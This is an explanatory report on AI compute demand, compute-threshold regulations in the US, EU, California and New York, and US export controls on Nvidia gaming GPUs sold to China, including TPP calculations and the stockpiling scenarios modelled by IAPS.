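| *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* | Amazon's cloud servers, 2013 | 1.2 | 1.6 times |
| *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* | Several types of cloud server | 0.63–0.94 | 0.43–0.87 times |
| *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* | Cloud servers at fixed and changing prices | about 0.5 | 0.32 times |

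*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) simulates halving the price of AI and reports an elasticity above 1, which it describes as empirical confirmation of the Jevons paradox. However, the result depends on how the simulation's designers assumed customers would behave.

### Why higher spending does not prove the paradox

The rise in spending and the 2026 rise in GPU rental prices are strong evidence against the forecast that cheaper methods would soon leave the industry with too many chips. But the rise in spending is much weaker evidence that cheaper methods caused it.

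If lower prices caused the whole 64% increase in capital spending in 2025, the implied elasticity of demand depends heavily on which price you choose. If AI became three times cheaper that year, in line with Epoch AI's estimate for algorithms, the elasticity would be about 1.45. If it became 32 times cheaper, the annual rate implied by the thousandfold fall in price for GPT-4-class models, the elasticity would be 1.14. Neither calculation allows for anything else that changed in 2025.

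Demand for AI computing power also grew for reasons other than lower prices. New models could do things that earlier ones could not at any price, and many people tried AI for the first time. Companies built data centres to keep up with rivals, or because investors expected large profits later. Economists would call these shifts in demand, since they raise the amount people buy at every price, whereas the Jevons paradox is about how much more people buy because the price has fallen.

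Cheaper AI can be a result of higher spending on compute as well as a cause of it. Developers find better algorithms through experiments, and experiments need compute. A company that doubles its research budget may therefore make AI cheaper.

*Expert Assessment* (2025) cites more direct evidence from Meta, which found that its electricity use for AI kept rising despite large efficiency gains, because those gains encouraged new uses. Meta knows which projects its engineers started after the gains, but it can't observe how much electricity it would have used without the gains, because some of those projects might have gone ahead anyway.

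### Efficiency standards and fixed limits

A government that wants to reduce total compute or electricity use cannot rely on efficiency standards alone. Suppose it required AI companies to halve the operations needed for each answer, and they passed on the whole saving to customers. Total compute would fall by 19% if the price elasticity of demand were 0.7, but rise by 41% if it were 1.5. The standard would still give people more AI for each unit of electricity, which may be a good reason to have it.

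A tax could keep the price from falling. *Position* (2026), which argues for taxing tokens, accepts that a tax might reduce the extra demand that cheaper AI creates. It suggests delaying the tax until AI has begun to transform economic growth, so that people can benefit from low prices first. The tax would have to keep changing to hold demand steady. If the cost fell tenfold, the tax would have to be nine times the new cost to keep the price the same. Existing customers would then have little reason to use more tokens, but better models could still attract new customers.

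A fixed limit on total compute caps its use however elastic demand is, provided the government can enforce it, but AI's abilities can still grow. Suppose the law limits any training run to 10^25 FLOP. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then after one year a run at the limit will produce a model that would originally have needed 3 × 10^25 FLOP. After five years, it will produce one that would have needed 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP, or 243 times the limit.

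To keep the most capable permitted model at about the same level, the government would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year. After five years, the limit would be about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly an eightieth of what DeepSeek used for V3. Many more companies and universities can afford runs of that size, so regulators would have far more organisations to watch. They would also have to estimate the rate of progress correctly. A limit left unchanged for five years would allow 32 times the original effective compute if algorithms improved only twofold each year, and about 1,000 times if they improved fourfold.

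A strict limit would probably also slow algorithmic progress, because without large experiments, developers would take longer to learn which ideas work at full scale. The effect would be stronger if the limit covered all research compute, not just single training runs.

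## Reporting rules triggered by training compute

The United States and the European Union have both used training compute as a trigger for regulation. Under these rules, a developer whose model's training uses more than a set number of operations must report it, test it or publish a safety plan. Neither limits how much compute a developer may use, so the rules reveal demand for compute but do not directly reduce it. The first was an executive order that President Joe Biden signed in October 2023 and Donald Trump revoked in January 2025. The European Union and California now have rules in effect, and New York's take effect in January 2027.

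### Biden's order of October 2023

Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) told the Commerce Department to collect two kinds of report. One came from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. They had to describe their training plans, who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected the training process and the weights from attack. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful, such as help with a biological weapon or find flaws in software.

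The other report came from anyone who owned or acquired a large computing cluster, and gave the cluster's location and total computing power. A cluster counted as large if it was in a single data centre, had network connections faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory carry out 10^20 operations per second.

For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general one. The protein model AlphaFold 2 would have fallen below even this lower threshold.

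Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president collect information from industry for national defence. On 26 January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that also runs export controls, sent a mandatory survey to the developers it had identified. In September it proposed a rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), that would require quarterly reports. Developers would tell BIS about any training run above 10^26 operations planned for the next six months, and would then have 30 days to answer its questions. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop.

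The proposal also changed the definition of a large cluster, raising the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second and dropping the condition that all the machines be in one data centre. The second change would have stopped companies from avoiding reporting by splitting a cluster between two buildings joined by a fast link.

BIS expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies, which would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year complying. At $200 an hour, that would cost the whole industry $1 million a year, while a single run of 10^26 operations costs well over $100 million. No developer would have bought fewer chips to avoid the paperwork. BIS also planned to use the reports to decide whether the government needed to stimulate the development of such models, so the reports could have increased demand for compute.

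### Counting the operations

A developer can estimate training compute from the design of the model:

- training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights. For each token, the computer multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations. Working back through the network to adjust the weights takes about four more per weight. In models such as DeepSeek V3, which use only some of their weights for each token, only those weights are counted.

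Small choices in how a rule counts operations can change whether a training run must be reported. Chips often do a multiplication and an addition in one step, and the BIS proposal counted this as two operations. Counting it as one would have halved every total and in effect doubled the threshold.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That is nearly four times the EU threshold and less than half the US one.

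The other method starts from the hardware:

- training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

The H100 has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, the same as the H800 in Denain and Wu's cost estimates. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s perform:

- 100,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 = 3.96 × 10^19 operations per second

The chips reach 10^26 operations in about 29 days. This takes 70 million chip-hours, which cost $140 million at $2 per chip-hour. At 25% utilisation, the same run would take 47 days and cost $225 million.

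A regulator can use each method to check the other. Meta used 30.84 million chip-hours for Llama 3.1 405B, enough for 1.1 × 10^26 operations at peak speed. The estimate from the model's design is about 35% of that, which is a plausible utilisation rate. A regulator who multiplied chip-hours by peak speed without adjusting for utilisation would have put the model above the American threshold.

The cluster threshold of 10^20 operations per second left a similar question open, because neither the order nor the 2024 proposal named a number format. A cluster of 100,000 H100s has a combined peak of 9.89 × 10^19 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, just under the threshold, but it is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which puts it well over. The proposal's phrase "theoretical maximum" suggests the faster format.

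### Foreign customers of cloud companies

The proposed quarterly reports covered American companies and people located in the United States. A foreign developer could have rented American chips over the internet without having to report, so Biden's order also dealt with the companies that rent them out.

In January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that combined instructions from two presidents. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) explains that Trump's January 2021 order called for American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. Biden's order added that these companies would have to tell the government when a foreign customer used their computers to train a large model that might be useful for cyberattacks, and who the customer was. Until the Commerce Department chose its own definition, this requirement applied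 to training runs of more than 10^26 operations on a cluster that met the 10^20 threshold.

Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to pass on the same information and keep records of each foreign customer's name, address, means of payment, contact details and the IP addresses they logged in from. According to Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer*, cloud companies would have had to report runs they knew or had reason to believe were taking place, and could have faced civil and criminal penalties.

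A customer could still have divided a project between two cloud companies so that neither saw a run above the threshold. The identity checks would have helped if the customer used the same name with both, because officials could have compared the companies' records.

### What happened after the revocation

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. By then, BIS had collected one set of survey answers, but the quarterly reports were still only a proposal. Trump then told agencies to review all their actions under the order and to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with his own AI policy, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes. The cloud proposal also stalled. A March 2025 copy of *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, its entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, lists it as not enacted.

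The 10^26 figure also appeared in an export rule from Biden's last days in office. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* describes a licence requirement for exporting the weights of closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with more than 10^26 operations. BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026.

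In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sorts models by what they can do. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) says that classified tests of hacking ability will identify the models it covers. Developers may then give the government 30 days to examine a model before they release it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the review is voluntary, so it could have gaps if major developers decline. Testing ability can catch a dangerous model that took little compute to train, but it requires a model to test and doesn't show the government who is planning a large training run.

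Checks on cloud customers returned in November 2026 in a narrower and stricter form. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced controls on renting out advanced chips, and these controls took effect on 19 November. They apply to customers whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

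The new rule requires a licence when such customers get remote access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance in one data centre or several linked ones (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026). Chip suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre has customers from these countries, and must treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

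An H100 has a total processing performance of about 15,800, so the trigger equals roughly 760 H100s. At 40% utilisation, that many chips would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The 2024 proposal would have required a report on a very large training run by a customer from any foreign country. The 2026 rule can block a much smaller amount of computing, but only for customers from certain countries.

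The rule's legal basis may be open to challenge. BIS had advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export, and had supported a bill that would give it power over remote access, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The House of Representatives passed that bill in January 2026 and it went to a Senate committee, Latham & Watkins reported. BIS issued the rule without waiting for the bill to become law.

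### The European and state rules

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, including to foreign developers who offer their models in the EU. A developer can argue that its model is harmless despite exceeding the threshold, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it considers the model equally capable.

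The EU counts the final pre-training run toward a model's training compute, along with all other computation meant to improve the model before release, such as generating synthetic data and fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples).

In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) expects the compute threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests. European officials cannot evaluate every model that might qualify, and the threshold gives them a clear place to start.

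In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that used a threshold of 10^26 operations. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold but requires less of developers. The law has been in force since January 2026 and covers developers who have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They must publish a report on each new model of this size when they release it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

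SB 53 also requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 applied to developers who had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the act close to California's law and added the same $500 million revenue test. Developers must publish their safety plans, report incidents within 72 hours and register with a new office in the state's financial regulator.

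| Rule | Trigger | Who is covered | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Order 14110, models | 10^26 operations (10^23 for biological data) | Developers | Report training plans, security and test results | Revoked January 2025 |
| US Order 14110, clusters | 10^20 operations per second | Owners of clusters | Report location and capacity | Revoked January 2025 |
| US cloud proposal | 10^26 operations, as an interim figure | Cloud companies with foreign customers | Verify identities, report large runs | Not enacted as of March 2025 |
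| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | Developers offering models in the EU | Evaluate models, reduce risks, report incidents | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations; further duties above $500 million revenue | Developers | Publish reports and safety plans, report incidents | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue | Large developers | Publish safety plans, report incidents, register | Due 1 January 2027 |
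| US Order 14409 | Hacking ability in classified tests | Developers who volunteer | Allow a 30-day review | In force |
| US remote-access rule | 12 million units of total processing performance | Chip suppliers and data centres serving customers from certain countries | Obtain a licence | In force |

### Why regulators chose training compute

A developer has to plan a large training run months ahead, so before the run starts it knows roughly how many operations the run will take, but not what the finished model will be able to do. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* gives arithmetic as an example. Early versions of GPT-3 could hardly add or multiply, and the ability seemed to appear suddenly in versions trained with about 2 × 10^22 operations. A compute threshold lets a government ask for precautions before such an ability appears.

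Some researchers think such jumps come from the way tests are scored. A model that gets nine digits of a ten-digit answer right scores zero, so steady improvement can look like a sudden leap. But in many uses a nearly correct answer is useless, and what matters to a regulator is when a model starts to get dangerous tasks entirely right.

A high threshold also exempts small developers. At 40% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million and 10^25 about $14 million. Hardly any university could pay either amount for a single model. Training at the biological threshold of 10^23 operations costs only about $140,000, so that threshold would have applied to many more laboratories.

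*The Role of Compute Thresholds* recommends using a training compute threshold only as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look. Most of the criticism concerns how well a fixed threshold can do even this.

### Better algorithms and a fixed number

Better algorithms weaken a fixed reporting threshold just as they weaken a fixed limit. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites research estimating that algorithmic progress in language models is equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, a model that needed 10^26 operations in late 2023 would need about 6 × 10^24 three years later, which is below even the EU threshold. DeepSeek V3's final training run was already below that threshold in December 2024.

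One answer is to update the threshold. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold, and Biden's order required the Commerce Department to revise the American ones regularly. But a lower threshold covers many more models. Only two models had passed 10^23 operations by 2017, and more than 200 had by 2024.

New abilities usually appear first in the largest models. If regulators and developers learn about a dangerous ability there, they have some time to prepare defences before smaller developers can reproduce it. A compute threshold can therefore still be useful, even though it will not stop the ability from spreading. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) makes a similar case for concentrating on the frontier, where society is likely to be least prepared.

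### Compute outside the final run

Final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, so a threshold for single models does not cover most research. It can also miss much of the capability a model gains after pre-training. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds*, many techniques applied at that stage improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some as much as a twentyfold increase. Ball says that many thresholds written before reasoning models appeared would have missed those models, although they were plainly at the frontier.

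Lawmakers have partly dealt with this by counting more kinds of compute. The EU includes synthetic data, California includes reinforcement learning, and the 2024 BIS proposal defined training broadly enough to cover pre-training and fine-tuning. Caputo doubts that the EU's wording can cover everything that makes reasoning models capable without being stretched quite far.

Even a complete count of operations understates how much hardware reinforcement learning occupies. Denain and Wu assume much lower utilisation for reinforcement learning than for pre-training. At 10% utilisation, 100,000 H100s would need almost four months to reach 10^26 operations, compared with 29 days at 40%.

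Inference compute is harder to include because nobody knows, when a model is trained, how many people will use it or how long it will reason over each answer. But additional inference compute can make the same model more capable and let a criminal run many copies at once. Caputo suggests that regulators monitor inference compute directly.

The cluster reports required by Biden's order would have given the government a far better picture of total demand for computing power than a list of finished models, because owners had to report a large cluster whether it trained models, ran experiments or served customers. The reports would not have shown how owners divided their chips between these uses. The EU, California and New York thresholds do not replace these reports.

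### The growing number of covered models

When BIS wrote its proposal in 2024, it believed that all or virtually all existing models had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. Training runs of that size will not stay rare, because training compute at the frontier has grown fivefold a year, a rate that takes it from 10^26 to 10^27 operations in about 17 months. At 40% utilisation, all the chips OpenAI used at the end of 2025 could together carry out 10^26 operations in roughly 40 hours.

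As chips get cheaper, smaller companies will pass the threshold too. Ball warns that a fixed threshold will eventually cover companies that can't afford to comply. Governments could prevent this by raising the threshold, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they let developers train equally capable models with less compute. These changes conflict because the threshold is used to measure both a model's capability and its developer's size.

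### Thresholds for companies

California and New York add a revenue test to their compute thresholds. Even as training runs of 10^26 operations become common, the heaviest duties will fall only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A revenue test alone would be too broad, since it would cover every large supermarket chain.

Ball would go further and regulate the company instead of the model. Developers now update their models almost every week, and future models may learn continually, so it is becoming harder to tell where one model ends and the next begins. Rules for a company could cover its research practices, its security and the models it uses only internally. In Ball's own proposal, developers could choose to be certified by private bodies that the government oversees, and in return would get protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

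A spending threshold could count all research compute, including experiments. If set at $100 million a year, it would cover companies the size of MiniMax and Z.ai. But in the years Denain and Wu examined, MiniMax's final training runs cost about $32 million in total and Z.ai's about $27 million, far too little for even one run of 10^26 operations.

Spending can be hard to measure when a developer gets its chips from an investor or parent company at a special price. Spreading research costs over several years, as OpenAI does, would also affect which year a company crossed the threshold. A regulator would need its own accounting rules, but company auditors already check this kind of information, unlike counts of operations.

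A revenue test can miss a start-up that uses billions of dollars from investors to train a model with 10^26 operations before it has anything to sell. In California, such a company would have to report safety incidents and publish a report when it released the model, but it would not have to publish a plan for catastrophic risks. A test that applied when either revenue or spending on compute passed a set amount would cover that company.

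## The RTX 4090 and the line between gaming chips and AI chips

Only the developer knows for certain whether a training run has passed a compute threshold. The US export rules for chips instead use the peak speed that a manufacturer advertises for a single chip, which is easier to check. In October 2023 the rules were revised, and the RTX 4090, then Nvidia's fastest gaming card, fell over the same limit as its data-centre chips. Ten weeks later Nvidia launched a version for China that was 2% below the limit.

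### How the rules define a controlled chip

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required companies to get a licence to export a chip to China if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers, was at least 4,800. A chip met the second condition if it could perform 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers.

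Nvidia's A100 data-centre chip scored 4,992 and had links of exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so it needed a licence. Gaming cards didn't need one because they have no fast links to other cards. The RTX 4090, which went on sale that same month, exchanges data at about 64 gigabytes per second through an ordinary slot in a home computer.

The condition on link speed separated gaming cards from AI chips well, but Nvidia could easily design around it. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), Nvidia sold the A800 and H800 in China, which were nearly identical to the A100 and H100 but had slower links. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s.

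BIS therefore dropped the condition on links a year later. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) kept the limit of 4,800 and defined the measure more exactly, as total processing performance (TPP):

- TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate steps a chip can do per second. Each step is one multiplication and one addition, so it counts as two operations. If a chip's score varies with bit length, the highest score counts.

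The 2023 rule also introduced performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Without it, a buyer could have got round the limit by combining many smaller data-centre chips. The table shows how the rule treats exports to China. Each chip falls under the first row that fits it.

| Chip | Sold for data centres | Sold only for other uses |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of at least 4,800 | Licence | Licence, or advance notice to BIS |
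| TPP of at least 1,600 and density of at least 5.92 | Licence | Exempt |
| TPP of at least 2,400 and density of at least 1.6 | Licence, or advance notice to BIS | Exempt |
| TPP of at least 1,600 and density of at least 3.2 | Licence, or advance notice to BIS | Exempt |

BIS normally refuses licences for China, so for a data-centre chip in the first two rows the rule amounted to a ban.

### The RTX 4090 and the RTX 4090D

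According to Nvidia's specifications, the RTX 4090 has 512 tensor cores and runs at 2.52 billion cycles per second. In each cycle, a tensor core can do 256 multiply-accumulate steps on 8-bit numbers. The card's TPP is therefore:

- 512 × 256 × 2.52 billion = 330.3 trillion steps per second
- 2 × 330.3 × 8 = 5,285

The RTX 4090's score is 10% over the limit. Nvidia advertises 1,321 trillion operations per second, twice the speed used for this score, because the card can skip half the work when at least two of every four numbers are zero. BIS doesn't count this saving. If it did, the cheaper RTX 4080 would also have been over the limit, with a score of about 6,200 instead of 3,100.

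To make the RTX 4090D, Nvidia switched off 56 of the RTX 4090's tensor cores and their accompanying graphics circuits. The remaining 456 tensor cores give a TPP of 4,707. The card lost 11% of its arithmetic speed but kept all its memory.

BIS uses the highest clock speed that the manufacturer claims. An RTX 4090D running at 2.57 billion cycles per second would reach the limit of 4,800, but the card stays below it because Nvidia advertises 2.52 billion.

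Three and a half weeks before the launch, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had warned companies against redesigning chips to fit just under a limit. If such a chip could do AI, she said, "I'm going to control it the very next day", according to PC Gamer's *US gov fires a warning shot at Nvidia*. BIS still left the limit at 4,800 when it revised the rules in April 2024.

### The 50-series

Nvidia launched its next gaming cards, the 50-series, in January 2025. It advertised their speed on 4-bit numbers, again assuming that the card can skip zeros. The fastest, the RTX 5090, has an advertised speed of 3,352 trillion operations per second. Without skipping zeros, the speed is half that, 1,676 trillion, which at 4 bits gives a TPP of 6,704.

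The version for China, the RTX 5090D, kept all 21,760 of the RTX 5090's general-purpose cores, which handle most of the computation in games. Nvidia reduced only the AI speed, to 2,375 trillion operations per second, for a TPP of 4,750. This came closer than the RTX 4090D to separating gaming from AI, since Chinese gamers lost very little, but it slowed AI by only 29%.

In April 2025 the US government also began to require licences for chips with high memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory. The reported limit was 1.4 terabytes per second, which the RTX 5090D exceeded. In August Nvidia released the RTX 5090D V2, which has less memory and a bandwidth below that limit.

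| Card | Launch | TPP | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | TPP limit of 4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | October 2022 | 5,285 | 24 | 1.01 | Over |
| RTX 4090D | December 2023 | 4,707 | 24 | 1.01 | Under |
| RTX 5090 | January 2025 | 6,704 | 32 | 1.79 | Over |
| RTX 5090D | January 2025 | 4,750 | 32 | 1.79 | Under |
| RTX 5090D V2 | August 2025 | 4,750 | 24 | 1.34 | Under |
| RTX 5080 | January 2025 | 3,602 | 16 | 0.96 | Under |

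Del Sozzo and colleagues list the same TPP and density thresholds in their 2026 account of the rules. The thresholds date from 2023, so they should have remained in force after BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the January 2025 rule on AI exports. On that basis, at the end of 2026 the full RTX 5090 needed a licence or advance notice for export to China, while the RTX 5080 and the RTX 5090D V2 needed neither.

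### The exemption for consumer chips

Most of these cards exceed the performance density threshold of 5.92, so the rule would cover them if Nvidia sold them for data centres. The RTX 4090D has a density of 7.7 and the RTX 5080 about 9.5. They are exempt because their total processing performance is below 4,800 and they are "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters".

The same silicon can therefore fall on either side of the line. Nvidia uses its AD104 chip in both the L4, a data-centre card, and the RTX 4070 Ti, a gaming card. The L4 has a TPP of about 1,940 and a density of 6.6, so exporting it to China requires a licence. The RTX 4070 Ti doesn't require one, even though it is faster, with a TPP of about 2,560 and a density of 8.7.

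BIS said it wanted to keep the wider 2023 thresholds from catching more and more consumer chips over time. It had chosen complicated rules over a broad ban to protect civilian trade with China. One commenter on the 2022 rule had warned against stopping American firms from selling consumer technology around the world. BIS also asked for suggestions for exempting more chips that would be of little use for training large AI systems.

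Gaming chips at or above 4,800 get a weaker exemption, called Notified Advanced Computing. The exporter tells BIS about the sale in advance, and BIS and other agencies have 25 days to object. The buyer must not be a military user. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) created a separate exception for sales that need no notice. BIS's *§ 740.8 Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)* also applies the notice procedure to companies headquartered in China, wherever they are located.

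The procedure is badly suited to selling gaming cards. BIS allows only one end user per notice and does not allow a distributor to take part. Nvidia sells gaming cards through distributors and shops to huge numbers of people, so it could hardly have filed a notice for every gamer in China. This helps explain why Nvidia designed special cards for China when it could in principle have filed notices. The procedure would be much easier for a company buying a batch of cards for its own use.

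### How the hardware differs

The table compares Nvidia's fastest gaming cards with data-centre chips of the same two generations, using Nvidia's specifications.

| | RTX 4090 | H100 | RTX 5090 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 5,285 | 15,832 | 6,704 | 36,000 |
| 16-bit training speed (trillion FLOP/s) | 165 | 989 | 210 | 2,250 |
| Memory (GB) | 24 | 80 | 32 | 192 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 1.0 | 3.35 | 1.8 | 8.0 |
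| Links to other chips (GB/s) | 64 | 900 | 128 | 1,800 |
| Power (watts) | 450 | 700 | 575 | 1,000 |

The gap in training speed is wider than the gap in TPP. When a model trains on 16-bit numbers, the chip usually keeps its running totals in 32 bits to avoid rounding errors. Nvidia's gaming cards do this at half speed, while the L40S, a data-centre card with the same chip as the RTX 4090, does it at full speed. TPP does not reflect this difference because it is based only on a chip's highest score.

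Data-centre chips also use less electricity for the same work. An H100 provides about twice as much TPP per watt as an RTX 4090, and a B200 about three times as much as an RTX 5090. Gaming cards also have large coolers, which make it harder to fit many cards into a server.

Nvidia's licence for its gaming drivers forbids using them in data centres, except for cryptocurrency mining. A large American company that ignored this would risk a lawsuit and lose technical support, but a buyer that Nvidia can't identify or sue faces less risk.

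The gaming card's great advantage is its price. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a study by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), says a high-end gaming card costs less than a tenth as much as a data-centre chip. A card with a third of the TPP at a tenth of the price gives more than three times as much arithmetic per dollar. IAPS puts this per-dollar advantage at three to six times, before accounting for the difficulty of making many cards work together.

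### Training and inference

Those problems matter most in training. A common rule of thumb is that training takes 16 bytes of memory per weight, to hold the weight, the latest correction to it and a record of earlier corrections. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B would need about 6.5 terabytes, the combined memory of 270 RTX 4090s or 81 H100s. The chips must also keep exchanging results, or they would end up training different models. An RTX 4090 takes about 31 seconds to send a terabyte to another card, while an H100 takes 2.2 seconds over its fast links. Those links usually connect only the eight chips in one server.

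Running a finished model depends more on memory. To write a token for a single user, a chip has to read every weight in use, so its memory bandwidth limits its speed. A model with 32 billion weights stored in 4 bits each takes up 16 gigabytes and fits on one RTX 4090. The card can write at most 63 tokens per second with this model, compared with 209 for an H100. Links between cards hardly matter because each card can run its own copy and serve its own users.

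Large models are much harder to run on gaming cards. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion weights, which take up 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each. Storing them requires at least 28 RTX 4090s, nine H100s or four B200s. The gaming cards would also have to pass intermediate results over the slow links between them for every token.

Inference is also part of training when developers use reinforcement learning, because the model has to generate many attempts at each task. If the model fits on gaming cards, a developer could generate the attempts on those and use data-centre chips to adjust the weights. A few data-centre chips could then support more training than they could on their own.

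Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that the TPP limits ignore memory size and bandwidth, although both matter a great deal for AI. In Nvidia's best data-centre chips, 16-bit speed has doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth have taken more than three years to double. Memory therefore increasingly limits chip performance in practice, and a rule based only on arithmetic speed is poorly suited to inference.

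### Could China stockpile gaming cards?

IAPS examined whether Chinese organisations could build large AI systems by buying as many gaming cards as possible. It interviewed experts on distributed computing and simulated three scenarios up to 2035.

In the baseline scenario, the buyers import cards legally but limit their purchases to avoid provoking stricter rules. IAPS considered this likely if China's own chip production remained weak and US policy changed little. In the massive-investment scenario, they spend heavily and keep broad access to the market. IAPS thought this implausible, because BIS would probably react, and treated it as an upper limit. In the improved-enforcement scenario, legal access shrinks and the buyers have to get some cards through illicit trade.

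A well-funded effort could assemble hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards over ten years. Better policy and enforcement would cut that number by roughly two-thirds. IAPS estimated that data-centre chips would train large models about three times as fast as gaming cards in 2025 and about five times as fast in 2035. Even so, the stockpile would be enough to reproduce GPT-4 quickly and, within five years, to train a model with as much compute as IAPS then expected GPT-5 to use.

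A rough calculation supports the claim about GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. It would take 100,000 RTX 4090s about ten weeks to perform that many operations at 20% of their 16-bit training speed. A run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, would take almost a year. The comparison with GPT-5 is less useful now, because OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, while IAPS expected a much larger run.

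The stockpile would still leave China behind the frontier. IAPS also expected it to provide at most about a fifth as much compute as chips made in China, so domestic production matters more. If Chinese AI chips became plentiful and had good software, few companies would want to build a data centre from gaming cards. Since January 2026, the United States has also let China buy H200s under conditions, which gives these companies another alternative.

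IAPS advised BIS to keep the distinction between consumer and data-centre chips for now, because nobody had proposed a technical definition that chip designers could not get round. It recommended that BIS look for one, and meanwhile track where gaming cards go and what buyers use them for. It advised BIS not to allow the notice procedure for organisations on its list of restricted buyers, or for any future gaming card well suited to large AI workloads. It wanted exporters who use the procedure to have to check their customers. IAPS also asked Congress to give BIS the $223 million it had requested for 2025, up from $191 million.

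The other recommendations are that chip companies cancel the warranty and end support for gaming cards used in data centres, take more care over which distributors they supply, and make gaming and data-centre chips more different. Nvidia already has a commercial reason to keep the two kinds of chip different, because it earns more when businesses buy data-centre chips. IAPS warned that this incentive could reverse if gaming cards became the only product Nvidia could sell to Chinese AI companies. Nvidia set the AI speed of the RTX 5090D just 1% below the limit, which suggests that it already wanted to offer China as much as the rules allowed.

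### Exempting gaming cards from hardware controls

The same problem arises with proposals to build controls into the chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes giving each AI chip a secure processor that could prove how the owner uses the chip, or block forbidden uses. Countries could use it to check that others were keeping to an agreement on AI.

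Aarne and Petrie think gaming cards could probably do without this processor, though they concede that the best ones are not dramatically weaker than data-centre chips and may be better value. They argue that a government or large company would need a great many cards to train a frontier model, and that larger purchases are easier to notice. Inspectors could visit data centres and ask distributors to show that a random sample of cards had gone to ordinary customers. They also think that training a frontier model across many home computers is unlikely ever to be feasible.

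They would still want some effort to make gaming cards less useful in large clusters. One idea is a small tax on cards with fast networking or the ability to run any software, which would encourage manufacturers to sell devices with more restrictions, such as games consoles.

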